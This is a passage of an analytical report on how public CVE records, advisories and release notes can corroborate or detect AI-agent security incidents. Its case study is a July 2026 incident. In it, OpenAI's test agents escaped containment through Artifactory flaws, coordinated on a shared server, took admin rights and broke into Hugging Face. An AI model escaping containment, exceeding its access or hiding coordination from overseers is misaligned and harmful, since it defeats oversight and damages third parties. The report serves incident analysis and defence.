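# Detecting undisclosed AI-agent security incidents from public software artifacts

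## What can public software records reveal about an AI-agent security incident?

An AI-agent security incident occurs when an AI system acting through software tools gains access that nobody meant it to have. For instance, it may break into another organisation's servers or get out of the closed environment in which its developer was testing it. The public mostly learns of such events from incident accounts published by the developer, the victim or the maker of the software involved, such as those from OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face after an incident in July 2026. These organisations choose what to publish, and outsiders don't have their logs. But an agent may get in through a flaw in software that many other people run, and a vendor that repairs such a flaw usually leaves public software records: release notes, code changes, entries in vulnerability databases and security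 advisories. Outsiders can compare these records with an incident account to check whether they are consistent.

### Flaw, exploitation and fix

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in a program that lets someone do what its security rules forbid. Exploitation is using the flaw, and the fix is the change that removes it. Each has its own date. A flaw can sit in a program for years before anyone exploits it, and attackers keep exploiting old flaws on machines that nobody has updated. A flaw is a zero-day if someone exploits it while the software's maker does not know of it or has not yet fixed it.

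Public records document software flaws well, fixes unevenly and exploitation poorly. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) combined a database of 418,263 vulnerability records with catalogs of exploited flaws, sensor data and online posts. They found evidence of exploitation for 3,758 vulnerabilities, under one per cent of the total. For most of these (2,401), the only exploitation date was the day a catalog listed the flaw, which can be years after the first attack. Sensors such as decoy machines supplied a first-hand date for 875. Dated evidence of a fix existed for 590, and another 821 had an undated link to a patch. None had a public record of when the vendor was told about the flaw.

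Studies of zero-days have therefore relied on private data. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a 2012 study in which Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used telemetry from 11 million computers to find 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The attacks lasted 312 days on average.

### The four kinds of record

Release notes are a vendor's list of what changed in a new version of its software. The developers write them when the version comes out and decide how much to include, so a complete release note can say only "bug fixes and improvements". On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, anyone with write access to a project can edit or delete a release, according to GitHub's *Managing releases in a repository*. GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025) describes an optional setting, available since October 2025, that locks the files of each new release and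 the tag that ties the release to a point in the code's history. The title and notes stay editable even with this setting on, so the files are stronger evidence than the notes.

The same developers write the code changes, usually some time before the release. If a program is open source, a reader can compare its code before and after a fix, and the differences are called the patch diff. Developers don't have to explain a change or mention security in the message that accompanies it. Each saved change has an identifier computed from its content, so altering the change would also alter the identifier, but a project's owners can remove the change from the public history. For locked releases, GitHub's *Immutable releases* describes a verifiable record that links the release to one change. Vendors of closed-source software generally don't publish code changes.

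The central vulnerability database is the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), in which each publicly disclosed flaw has its own identifier and record. The bodies that assign identifiers and publish records are CVE Numbering Authorities, and many of them are vendors writing about their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, a record must contain:

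- at least one product that has the flaw or may have it
- the type or cause of the flaw, which may follow later if the authority cannot yet determine it
- a description in prose
- a link to at least one other public document about the flaw

A CVE record should include the fixed version but doesn't have to, and credits are optional. Once an authority makes an identifier public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. Some authorities miss the deadline. MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* has a form for reporting identifiers that appear in an advisory but have no published record. After publication, the authority can correct, split or reject a record or merge it with another, and it must explain a rejection.

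The dates in a CVE record are easy to misread. The reserved date is when an authority set the identifier aside. The CVE Program warns in its description of the record format that this is not necessarily when anyone discovered the flaw or told the vendor, and the format has a separate field for the date the authority assigned the identifier to a particular flaw. The published date is when the record first appeared on the CVE list. The updated date is when the record last changed, which may mean a newly added version or a corrected typo. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy point out that the record has no field for the date the fix was released. A reader has to take the version numbers from the record and look up their release dates elsewhere.

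Lutra Security's *Private Release Bundle versions may be disclosed under specific configurations* (2026) reproduces the public record for CVE-2026-65926, a flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. JFrog, which assigns its own CVE identifiers, reserved this one on 23 July 2026 and published the record on 12 August. The flaw affects versions before 7.146.35, and versions from 7.161.0 up to but not including 7.161.16. This implies that 7.146.35 and 7.161.16 contain the fix, but the record does not show when JFrog released them. The record credits a person at OpenAI as "finder". Other roles in the format include "reporter", for whoever notified the vendor, and "tool", for software that helped to find the flaw. The credit does not show how the finder came across the flaw, and the record contains no statement that anyone exploited it.

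The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies CVE records, typically within an hour, and adds severity scores and lists of vulnerable products to some of them. NVD staff use only public material for these additions, so an NVD entry is not independent confirmation of anything in the original record.

A security advisory tells users which versions of a product have a flaw and how to fix it. Vendors and open-source maintainers write most of them. A vendor that acts as a numbering authority must keep a public page for advisories or similar information, accessible without a login. GitHub's *Repository security advisories* explains that maintainers can draft an advisory, develop the fix in private, and have an identifier reserved before publication. GitHub's *Editing a repository security advisory* describes how they can later revise the description, affected versions, severity and credits.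 The public sees only the current version. Some vendors also issue advisories in CSAF, a machine-readable format. OASIS Open's *OASIS Common Security Advisory Framework v2.0 Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2025) announced its approval as an international standard. A CSAF advisory can include the date of the vendor's fix, which a CVE record lacks. The CVE Program forbids an authority to contradict its own CVE record in its advisory, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

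### Late records and missing ones

Disclosure lag is the time between an event, such as exploitation or a fix, and its appearance in a public record. Some of this lag is deliberate. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes the usual practice, in which a discoverer contacts the vendor through an intermediary and the vendor gets a fixed period to release a patch before anyone publishes the details. Publishing earlier would tell attackers about a flaw that users cannot yet fix.

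In a silent fix, a vendor releases a security fix without describing it as one, and may never do so. The CVE Program recommends disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when people outside the vendor need to act or assess their risk, but does not require it. When a vendor repairs its own servers, customers have nothing to install, and even if the vendor announces the repair, it may not give the date. For example, in an August 2026 advisory on a critical Artifactory flaw, JFrog told customers that affected cloud systems "have already been fortified" but did not say when.

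### An invented case, day by day

Suppose an AI agent under test exploits a flaw in a package server on day 0. Its developer reports the flaw to the server's vendor on day 10. The vendor releases a fixed version on day 20 and publishes an advisory and a CVE record on day 30.

On day 0, an outsider can know nothing about the flaw. The vendor doesn't know about it either, which makes it a zero-day, and any evidence is in private logs. Little changes on day 10, because the report is also private. If the vendor reserves an identifier that day, the CVE list shows at most a number marked as reserved, and the description and links are added later, according to NVD's *CVE FAQs*. The CVE Program also advises its secretariat not to name the authority responsible for an identifier that is not yet public.

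On day 20 anyone can download the new version. If the release notes mention a security fix, outsiders learn that there was a flaw. If they mention only "improved token handling", the fix is silent for now, and only someone who reads the code closely might suspect its purpose.

On day 30, the advisory and the record describe the flaw, list the affected versions and perhaps include a credit. An outsider can now tell from the fixed version's release date that the fix came out on day 20. The reserved date suggests, but doesn't prove, that the vendor knew of the flaw by day 10. Nothing shows that the exploitation happened on day 0, so an outsider can calculate the ten-day lag from fix to disclosure but not the thirty-day lag from exploitation to disclosure.

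Developers usually fix a software vulnerability before it is publicly disclosed. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reports that the fix came first for about 86 per cent of the vulnerabilities in its sample, and disclosure came first for 6 per cent.

### Which claims a record can bear on

Incident accounts mix claims about software with claims about events. Records bear on the software.

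| Claim in the account | What a reader can compare it with | Why the comparison may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which product had the flaw | CVE record, advisory | Some products fall outside the CVE list |
| When the fix came out | Release date of the fixed version | Vendors may repair hosted services earlier, without a public date |
| Whether the flaw was new | Older records and releases | An earlier fix refutes the claim, but finding none is weak support |
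| How many flaws there were | Number of CVE identifiers | Authorities count flaws that need separate fixes, and use one identifier when unsure |
| Who reported it | Credits | Credits are optional |

The CVE Program advises against assigning identifiers to products that were never publicly available, which include test environments that AI developers build for their own use. An agent could escape from one through a serious flaw and leave no CVE record. An agent could also break in without a software flaw, by using a password it finds in a file or a permission that an administrator set too broadly, and the vendor would have nothing to fix. Missing credits are even weaker evidence than missing records, because on GitHub only the creator of an advisory can add credits, according to GitHub's *Creating a repository security advisory*.

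These records exist to help people who run the software decide whether to update it. They don't show what the agent did once inside, when staff noticed or what data it took. The CVE format has optional free-text fields for exploits and for a timeline, but a vendor that filled them in would know only what the developer or the victim had told it about the incident.

### Corroborating, contradicting, detecting

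Outsiders can use public software records to try to corroborate a published account of an incident, contradict it, or detect an incident that nobody has announced. Each task is harder than the one before it.

When an account of an incident includes details that readers can check against public records, even one match gives it some support. If the developer in the invented case wrote that its agent had used a zero-day in the package server and that the vendor fixed it on day 20, the release date and the CVE record would support the claims about the flaw and the fix. But those records would be equally consistent with an employee having found the flaw by reading the code, with no agent involved.

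A public record contradicts an account only if the two contain precise statements that cannot both be true. A release on day 20 does not necessarily contradict an account that puts the fix on day 15, because the vendor might have given the developer an early patch or repaired its cloud service first. A missing record is seldom a contradiction, because much of the system is voluntary. The clearest contradiction would be an older release that had already fixed a flaw that the account describes as unknown at the time.

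An outsider trying to detect undisclosed incidents has no account of an incident to narrow the search, so they must consider every fix that every vendor releases. A flaw that an agent exploited looks the same in a CVE record as one that a student reported. Researchers judge detection by precision, the share of flagged items that are real, and recall, the share of real items that are flagged. High precision is very difficult to achieve when real items are rare. Suppose that 10 fixes out of 10,000 follow from agent incidents, and that a method catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 109 fixes, of which about 100 would be false alarms, so its precision would be roughly 8 per cent. Its recall would be 90 per cent, but in practice nobody could calculate that without a list of the incidents that companies had not disclosed.

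## How well do the records match the accounts of the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment through flaws in JFrog's package server, Artifactory. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Many other organisations run Artifactory, so JFrog released fixes, which are documented in release notes, advisories and CVE records. These records support much of what OpenAI has said about the software but contain very little about the agents.

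### The incident

The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report, which the security firm Tenable's newsletter, *Vulnerability Watch*, dates to 27 August 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents still had to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to its own copy of Artifactory, which could fetch packages from outside. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

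The agents had begun misusing Artifactory during training runs two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. They didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them all a shared login. On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to make the server fetch outside addresses for them, which gave them indirect access to the internet. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renews access tokens and became administrators of the server. An alert the next day led OpenAI's staff to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

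The agents' traffic brought the Artifactory server down late on 4 July. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They rebuilt the server, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again. They collected login details left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used some of these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production workers and download four private code repositories. On 13 July they also took control of the rebuilt server through another flaw.

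Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July because its own investigation had found Hugging Face login details. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

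More detail came out over the following weeks. JFrog published a blog post on 27 July, and Hugging Face had released a technical timeline by 28 July. OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and then published the technical report. It also brought in two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

### The dates side by side

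The table below compares the dates in these accounts with those in public software records. The release dates come from JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, and the advisory dates come from JFrog's advisory page. The dates on which JFrog reserved CVE identifiers come from CVE records republished by OpenCVE (2026) and in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | In the companies' accounts | In public software records |
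|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First message from one agent to others | |
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet through Artifactory | |
| 26 June | Agents exploit the token flaw | |
| 4–5 July | Server outage; OpenAI finds the compromise | |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the token flaw to JFrog | |
| 9 July | Agents begin using a flaw in Artifactory's image cache | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
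| 13 July | Agents exploit a flaw in Artifactory's handling of RubyGems | |
| 15 July | | JFrog releases 7.146.27, which fixes the token flaw |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | |
| 22 July | | JFrog reserves an identifier for the token flaw |
| 25 July | | JFrog reserves an identifier for the cache flaw |
| 27 July | JFrog confirms that the product was Artifactory | Advisories for the token and RubyGems flaws; fix for the RubyGems flaw |
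| 12 August | | Fix and advisory for the cache flaw |
| Late August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | A US government catalog lists the cache flaw as exploited |

The flaw in handling RubyGems, which are code packages for the Ruby programming language, let a user run code on the server. The cache flaw let a user replace a trusted software image, a ready-to-run bundle of programs, with another.

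For each of the three flaws, the lags are as follows.

| Flaw | First known use | Fix | Advisory | Use to fix | Fix to advisory | Use to advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token flaw (CVE-2026-65616) | 26 June | 15 July | 27 July | 19 days | 12 days | 31 days |
| RubyGems flaw (CVE-2026-65617) | 13 July | 27 July | 27 July | 14 days | 0 days | 14 days |
| Cache flaw (CVE-2026-66384) | 9 July | 12 August | 12 August | 34 days | 0 days | 34 days |

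OpenAI is the only source for the dates of first use. From JFrog's records alone, an outsider could have calculated only the lag from fix to advisory, which was 12 days for the token flaw and zero for the others. The June compromise appears in a timeline that the software developer Simon Willison compiled from OpenAI's Black Hat talk, which took place 40 days after the compromise.

JFrog released a fix for the token flaw nine days after OpenAI reported it. OpenAI gives no reporting dates for the other two flaws, so JFrog's response times for those can only be estimated. OpenAI had countermeasures against the RubyGems flaw in place early on 20 July, a week before JFrog's fix. JFrog reserved the identifier for the cache flaw 18 days before releasing the fix, so it had probably known about the flaw for at least that long. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), its blog post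 of 27 July, calls a vendor that sits on a reported zero-day for weeks "a gift to attackers". However, JFrog may have taken longer to fix the cache flaw because it rated the flaw only medium in severity and fixed it along with about 20 others.

### What the records corroborate

The records and the accounts name the same product. OpenAI's disclosure did not name the package server, but Willison (2026) noted on 28 July, in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, that JFrog's post had confirmed it was Artifactory. This match is weak evidence alone, because JFrog had named the product outright. The descriptions of the flaws are better evidence.

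OpenAI writes that agents with an ordinary login exploited an error in how Artifactory checked tokens to obtain administrator rights. JFrog's advisory for CVE-2026-65616 describes a faulty signature check on refresh tokens that allows users who aren't administrators to obtain an administrator token. These descriptions are so specific that they almost certainly refer to the same flaw. The companies' descriptions of the RubyGems flaw also match, since both describe unsafe processing of Ruby packages that could let a user run code on the server. OpenAI gives the CVE number of the cache flaw, so identifying it doesn't require comparing descriptions.

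OpenAI reported these flaws to JFrog, and the two companies worked together to reproduce them and test the patches, so JFrog's records are not independent confirmation of OpenAI's account. But JFrog had to find and fix the errors in its own code, and a vendor has little reason to publish an advisory about a high-severity flaw that its product never had. The records are therefore good evidence that the flaws were real and of the kind OpenAI describes.

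The records also support OpenAI's claim that the flaws were zero-days. According to JFrog's advisories, the token flaw was in every version before 7.146.27, which came out 19 days after the agents first used the flaw. The RubyGems flaw was in six lines of Artifactory releases, and on the two lines that JFrog's notes cover in detail, the first fixed versions came out on 27 July. The first versions without the cache flaw came out on 12 August. In each case, the agents used the flaw before JFrog released any version it lists as fixed. The only evidence that JFrog didn't already know about any of the flaws when OpenAI reported them is JFrog's own statement.

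The credits in the vulnerability records link some of JFrog's fixes to OpenAI. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921* (2026), *CVE-2026-66014* (2026) and *CVE-2026-66018* (2026), the official records of three flaws that JFrog fixed on 27 July, each credit a person at OpenAI as the finder. The record for the cache flaw, which was fixed in August, also credits a person at OpenAI. Another August record, in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-68759* (2026), credits "OpenAI" without naming a person.

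It's harder to work out how many of the July flaws came from OpenAI. Willison counted eight CVEs credited to its staff in the notes for version 7.161.15, released on 27 July. ToolsLib (2026) repeated a count of eight from the news site BleepingComputer. The notes now list nine CVEs and credit nobody. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65922* (2026) credits one of the nine to a researcher at Oligo Security, which leaves at most eight for OpenAI, so the counts may well be right. JFrog may have edited the notes since Willison read them, or Willison may have taken the names from the CVE records.

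A credit to OpenAI doesn't show that an agent found the flaw, let alone exploited it. OpenAI writes that after the incident it used its own models to search important infrastructure for vulnerabilities, and that search could have produced many of these reports. JFrog writes that it works with OpenAI's security teams continually and had done so before. The CVE format has a field for how someone discovered a flaw, which might have distinguished these cases, but JFrog set it to "UNKNOWN" in all four of the official records above.

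The number of advisories was also unusual. JFrog's advisory page lists 13 dated 27 July and 25 dated 12 August, but only two from the two years before that. The increase is consistent with OpenAI's models being very good at finding flaws in Artifactory. However, it began six days after OpenAI's public statement, so it could not have provided an early warning.

### One zero-day or several

Early accounts described the agents escaping through a single zero-day. Hugging Face's technical timeline, which Willison quotes, describes "a zero-day in the package registry cache proxy", and Willison described the escape the same way. JFrog's post of 27 July, published the same day as its 13 advisories, instead described the agents chaining together multiple "vulnerabilities".

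These statements are compatible, since Hugging Face was investigating an attack on its own servers and could not see inside OpenAI's network. One flaw might also have been enough to reach the internet, while others served different purposes. Still, JFrog's records were a sign that the early accounts were incomplete, and OpenAI's later accounts were more detailed. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists three uses of Artifactory flaws that OpenAI described at Black Hat: the one that first gave agents internet access in May, the token flaw in June and the RubyGems flaw in July. The technical report added the cache flaw.

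Even with all this detail, nobody outside the companies can tell which flaw let the agents out in July. The three flaws with known CVE numbers are poor candidates:

- OpenAI blocked the functions affected by the token flaw on 5 and 6 July, before the agents got out again.
- The RubyGems flaw came into play on 13 July, when the agents had already been on the internet for five days.
- OpenAI places the cache flaw in a set of actions against its own infrastructure that, it writes, did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in.

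OpenAI attributes the July escape to "a separate, previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory", but its narrative gives no CVE number. According to its timeline, the agents were again making the server fetch outside addresses. JFrog fixed three flaws of this kind on 27 July, in the parts of Artifactory that handle Cargo, Ansible and Terraform packages. OpenAI may mean one of these or a different flaw. The records corroborate three other flaws that agents used at various points, but an outsider can't match a record to the flaw most directly responsible for the incident.

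Readers who followed the link in JFrog's post could easily have missed the token flaw as well. The link leads to the notes for the 7.161 series, where the token flaw isn't among the nine CVEs listed for the 27 July release. It is further down the same page, in the notes for 7.146.27. The counts of eight flaws that circulated in late July therefore left out the one that first gave the agents administrator rights.

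### Fixes older than the incident

Three of the 13 advisories of 27 July concern flaws that JFrog had fixed much earlier. JFrog fixed CVE-2026-65618, another flaw that lets a user make the server send requests, in version 7.133.6. It fixed CVE-2026-42016, an error in checking what a token permits, in 7.133.11. It fixed CVE-2026-42017, which could expose privileged credentials, in 7.133.21 for one release series and 7.146.8 for another. JFrog had reached 7.146.15 by 26 May, so all three fixes were available in the 7.146 series at least two months before the advisories.

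JFrog's advisories don't name a finder for any of the three flaws. But they came out on the same day as the advisories for the flaws that agents had used, and others grouped them together. *NCSC-2026-0272* (2026), an advisory from the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre (NCSC-NL), describes the two older token problems alongside the 26 June token flaw and the RubyGems flaw, and cites OpenAI's statement about the incident. A reader of that advisory might conclude that the agents had used all of these flaws.

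This matters because both companies described the flaws as unknown. If the agents had exploited a flaw that JFrog fixed months earlier, it would not have been a zero-day, and OpenAI would have been running outdated software in an environment meant to contain agents that were good at hacking.

The records can't settle this because OpenAI's narrative and timeline omit both the version of Artifactory OpenAI had installed and the flaw the agents used in May. If OpenAI was running 7.133.5 in May, CVE-2026-65618 was present and agents could have used it to reach the internet. If it was running any 7.146 version, that flaw was already gone and the agents must have used another. Several flaws in JFrog's advisories let a user make the server fetch outside addresses, and OpenAI's description could fit more than one. Even an old version number would not prove that agents used an old flaw, because a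 newer one might also have been present.

The version also matters because JFrog maintains several release series at once and fixes them at different times. CVE-2026-42018, from the August advisories, allowed someone without a login to obtain an anonymous user's token. JFrog fixed it in 7.146.8, before 26 May, but the older 7.133 series had no fix until 7.133.28. That release must be later than 27 July, because that day's advisories list 7.133.27 as the fixed version for other flaws. In early July, the flaw was therefore already fixed for some customers but still open for those on 7.133.

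According to JFrog's advisories, the token, RubyGems and cache flaws had not been fixed in any version when the agents first used them, so OpenAI could not have avoided them by updating.

### No mention of exploitation

JFrog's release notes for 15 July, 27 July and 12 August don't mention OpenAI or any exploitation of the flaws, and neither do the advisories. JFrog acknowledged the exploitation in a blog post on 27 July, but an administrator who read only the release notes would have learned of the flaws but not that they had been exploited.

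The notes might even have made the update look less urgent to administrators who had Anonymous Access switched off. This setting lets people use Artifactory without logging in, and it is off by default. The security notice for 7.146.27 warns of a critical attack if the customer has enabled it. But in OpenAI's account of 26 June, the agents used an ordinary login that OpenAI had given them, and the CVE record also describes an attacker with a basic account. The notice could still be accurate, because it concerns several flaws in combination.

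CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, adds a marker to many CVE records showing whether it knows of any exploitation. It marked CVE-2026-65616, the token flaw, "none" on 27 July, a month after agents had used it. OpenCVE's copy of the record, generated in early August, also gives an estimated chance of exploitation below 1 per cent. It lists a vendor fix as unavailable, although JFrog had released one three weeks earlier.

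Of all the records, CISA's exploitation marker of "none" for this flaw comes closest to contradicting OpenAI's account. The two are still compatible, because the marker reflects what CISA knew about the flaw at the time, and OpenAI had not yet explained which flaws its agents used. CISA also gave "none" to the three July flaws credited to OpenAI, and for those it may be correct. The marker can mean either that nobody exploited a flaw or that nobody had told CISA about it.

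CISA also keeps a catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which US agencies and many companies use to decide what to fix first. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*, reported on 28 August that CISA had added the cache flaw and CVE-2026-53362, a flaw in the Linux operating system. The cache flaw entered the catalog about seven weeks after its first known use. OpenAI writes that on 19 July agents found a public exploit for the Linux flaw and adapted it to take over one of OpenAI's machines.

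CISA may have relied on OpenAI's technical report when it added the two flaws to its catalog. If so, the listing confirms little more than that OpenAI made the claim. CISA added the flaws at about the same time as the report came out, and they are the ones that OpenAI identifies by CVE number in its narrative. The batch that Paganini reported doesn't include the token flaw or the RubyGems flaw, which OpenAI describes at length without numbers. Both listed flaws also belong to the attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI treats as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

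### Whether the 15 July entry named the flaw

JFrog's release notes now list CVE-2026-65616 under version 7.146.27, dated 15 July, but JFrog must have added the identifier later. The CVE record shows that JFrog reserved it on 22 July, a week after the release and a day after OpenAI's announcement. The notes therefore don't show that JFrog had publicly identified the token flaw by 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the attack.

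The rest of the original wording is uncertain. The security notice in the entry is identical to the one in the releases of 27 July. JFrog may have written it on 15 July and reused it, or written it on 27 July and added it to the older entry. The entry also briefly describes a fix, without a CVE number, for a flaw that could give a low-privileged user greater rights. That could be the original announcement of the token fix, although JFrog doesn't connect the two. If either text was there on 15 July, JFrog announced a security fix on the first day and added only the details later. If neither was, JFrog left the fix unannounced for up to 12 days. JFrog's page has no change history, so settling the question would require a copy saved in the days after the release.

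Other entries on the page raise the same doubt. The 16 July entry lists a CVE whose advisory is dated 12 August, and the 21 July entry lists one whose advisory is dated 25 August. JFrog probably added these identifiers to the old entries later. Otherwise, it missed the CVE Program's 72-hour deadline for publishing the records by weeks. JFrog's documents are also inconsistent about which version fixed the second flaw, CVE-2026-70548. The release notes list it under both 7.146.29 and 7.146.36, while the detailed advisory gives only 7.146.36 as the patched version.

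The date at the top of a release note is the release date, but the text below it may have been written at a different time. So the notes are good evidence of when a fix became available but weak evidence of what customers knew then. JFrog has since moved its detailed notes for new releases behind a login.

### "Fully patched" within two days

JFrog updated its blog post on 5 August to add that OpenAI had "a fully patched system" within two days of "the first security event". This is hard to reconcile with the published dates. The agents first exploited the token flaw on 26 June, OpenAI reported it on 6 July and JFrog's fix came out on 15 July.

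The claim could be true in a narrower sense. If JFrog was counting from 5 July, when OpenAI discovered the compromise, OpenAI did have a rebuilt server within two days. But by OpenAI's description, it had removed the shared login and blocked the vulnerable functions, which is not the same as installing a corrected version. Willison's timeline of the Black Hat talk describes the zero-day as patched at this stage, so the speakers may have used "patched" loosely. JFrog might also have given OpenAI an early patch that never appeared in the public notes.

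If the first event was the 19 July alert, two days later would be 21 July. By then OpenAI had removed Artifactory from the research environment. JFrog released its public fix for the RubyGems flaw on 27 July and for the cache flaw on 12 August, so a "fully patched" system on 21 July would again have needed private patches.

No record strictly contradicts JFrog's statement, because JFrog didn't say which event it was counting from or what it meant by "fully". But the statement doesn't mean that the danger had passed in two days, because the rebuilt server still had the flaws that agents used on 9 and 13 July.

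JFrog's statement that OpenAI reported the flaws "immediately" needs a similar qualification. OpenAI reported the token flaw one day after finding the compromise, but ten days after the agents first used the flaw. In its narrative, OpenAI gives no date for when it told JFrog about the flaw that let agents reach the internet on 26 May, although one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access around that time.

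### What no record showed beforehand

Before the companies made public statements, the public records contained nothing about what the agents were doing. The messages in May could hardly have left a public trace, because agents wrote them on a server that only OpenAI could see, with a login that OpenAI had given them. The agents also didn't exploit a flaw to write them, so JFrog had nothing to fix. The narrative in OpenAI's report starts with a file that an agent wrote to the server on 8 May, but the timeline at the end of the report lists one from 20 April.

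The May flaw and the June compromise involved vulnerable software, but JFrog did not learn of the token flaw until July. Its release notes for the 7.146 series list three releases, on 10 June, 29 June and 8 July, between the first internet access on 26 May and the fix on 15 July. The notes for these releases describe new features and ordinary bug fixes, and list no CVEs. The 8 July release, two days after OpenAI's report, added optional limits on which folders certain functions could use, but nothing in the notes links it to the incident.

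The outage of 4 July was also invisible from outside, because it affected OpenAI's internal server and not JFrog's cloud service. OpenAI's monitoring produced alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but OpenAI says the people in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' message board. Since they missed it with access to the logs, an outsider reading release notes would almost certainly have missed it too.

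Inside Hugging Face, the agents exploited flaws in a service that the company runs itself, so JFrog's records have no bearing on that half of the incident. The best evidence for it comes from the companies' private logs. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, each company had independently found the same login details and the same outside account where agents had stored files. Hugging Face's later timeline and OpenAI's report also agree on the rented computing environment that the agents used as their base and on the kinds of flaws they exploited. This agreement is weaker evidence than the 20 July match because the companies had been in contact for a week by the time Hugging Face published its timeline.

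The first public record connected with the incident was the Artifactory release of 15 July. Hugging Face announced the attack the next day, but nothing in JFrog's notes connected the release to it. Readers could make the connection from 27 July, when JFrog published the advisories and confirmed that the agents had escaped through its software.

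## How often are security fixes released without being announced?

JFrog may have left its fix for the token flaw unannounced for up to 12 days in July 2026. That would be suspicious only if vendors normally announced such fixes immediately. Researchers' estimates of the share of security fixes released silently range from about 15 per cent to about 99 per cent, largely because they define "silent" differently. Most of this research covers open-source software, where anyone can read the code changes.

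### Fixes missing from release notes

*Open or Sneaky?* (Imtiaz, Khanom and Williams, 2021) covers 4,377 advisories about open-source packages, which are pieces of code that other programs reuse. The advisories came from the security company Snyk's database as of March 2021 and spanned seven package ecosystems, such as npm for JavaScript and Maven for Java. Two of the researchers looked for the release notes for 350 of the advisories, 50 from each ecosystem. This gave them 499 cases to check, because projects sometimes fix a flaw in several versions.

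The release notes mentioned the fix in 307 of 499 cases (61.5 per cent). Of the other 192, 136 had no release notes that the researchers could find, and 56 had notes that did not mention the fix.

Many of the mentions would have meant little to an ordinary user. Only 198 notes, about 40 per cent of all cases, used the word "security" or "vulnerability". Another 44 just linked to the code change or summarised it in terms like "Remove unnecessary escape in Regex".

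Python packages mentioned the fix in 83 per cent of cases and Maven packages in 41 per cent. Where notes existed, they were no more likely to mention high-severity flaws than medium-severity ones. Packages that many other projects depended on were no more likely to mention fixes than the rest. So an outsider can't assume that a popular project would have announced a serious fix. The 61.5 per cent figure is not an estimate for open-source software as a whole, because half of the sampled flaws had no CVE, compared with a quarter of the full collection.

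In the same study, the median release came four days after the fix entered the public code, but a quarter took 20 days or more. About 69 per cent of advisories appeared after the release, with a median lag of 25 days. JFrog's advisory for the token flaw came 12 days after the fix, which was fairly quick by the standards of these packages.

### Code changes that don't mention a vulnerability

In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined the code changes that fixed 832 CVEs in Maven packages. They called a fix silent if the code change didn't link to a bug report, a discussion or any other page about the vulnerability. Of the fixes, 361 (43.4 per cent) were silent. The definition ignores release notes, so a project could still announce a "silent" fix prominently when it released the new version.

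Silent fixes were about as likely as other fixes to be released before the CVE's NVD entry appeared. Among the 593 CVEs for which the researchers could date every step, the fixed version came first for 81.6 per cent of silent fixes and 82.8 per cent of the others.

Of the 257 projects in the study, 51 were inconsistent, fixing some flaws silently and others openly. These 51 accounted for 59 per cent of the CVEs. Some inconsistency is expected in a project with many flaws, but it means that a silent fix from a project that usually announces its fixes isn't necessarily a sign of anything unusual.

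*On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages* (Islam and Zacchiroli, 2026) used software to rate 50,673 commit messages for security fixes, dating from 1999 to October 2025. About 59 per cent of those on GitHub were rated "poor" or "very poor", compared with 22 per cent on other hosting sites. The ratings depend on how many kinds of relevant term a message contains, so they measure usefulness more than secrecy. For example, a message consisting only of a CVE identifier would be rated poor, while "fix bug" would be rated medium.

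*Learning to Catch Security Patches* (2020) applied a simpler test, checking whether the message contained any security-related term. It found none in 15 per cent of security fixes for the network analyser Wireshark, 37 per cent for Linux and 99 per cent for the encryption library OpenSSL. These fixes were for flaws listed in the NVD, so the flaws were on the public record even when the message didn't mention security.

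### Fixes without a CVE

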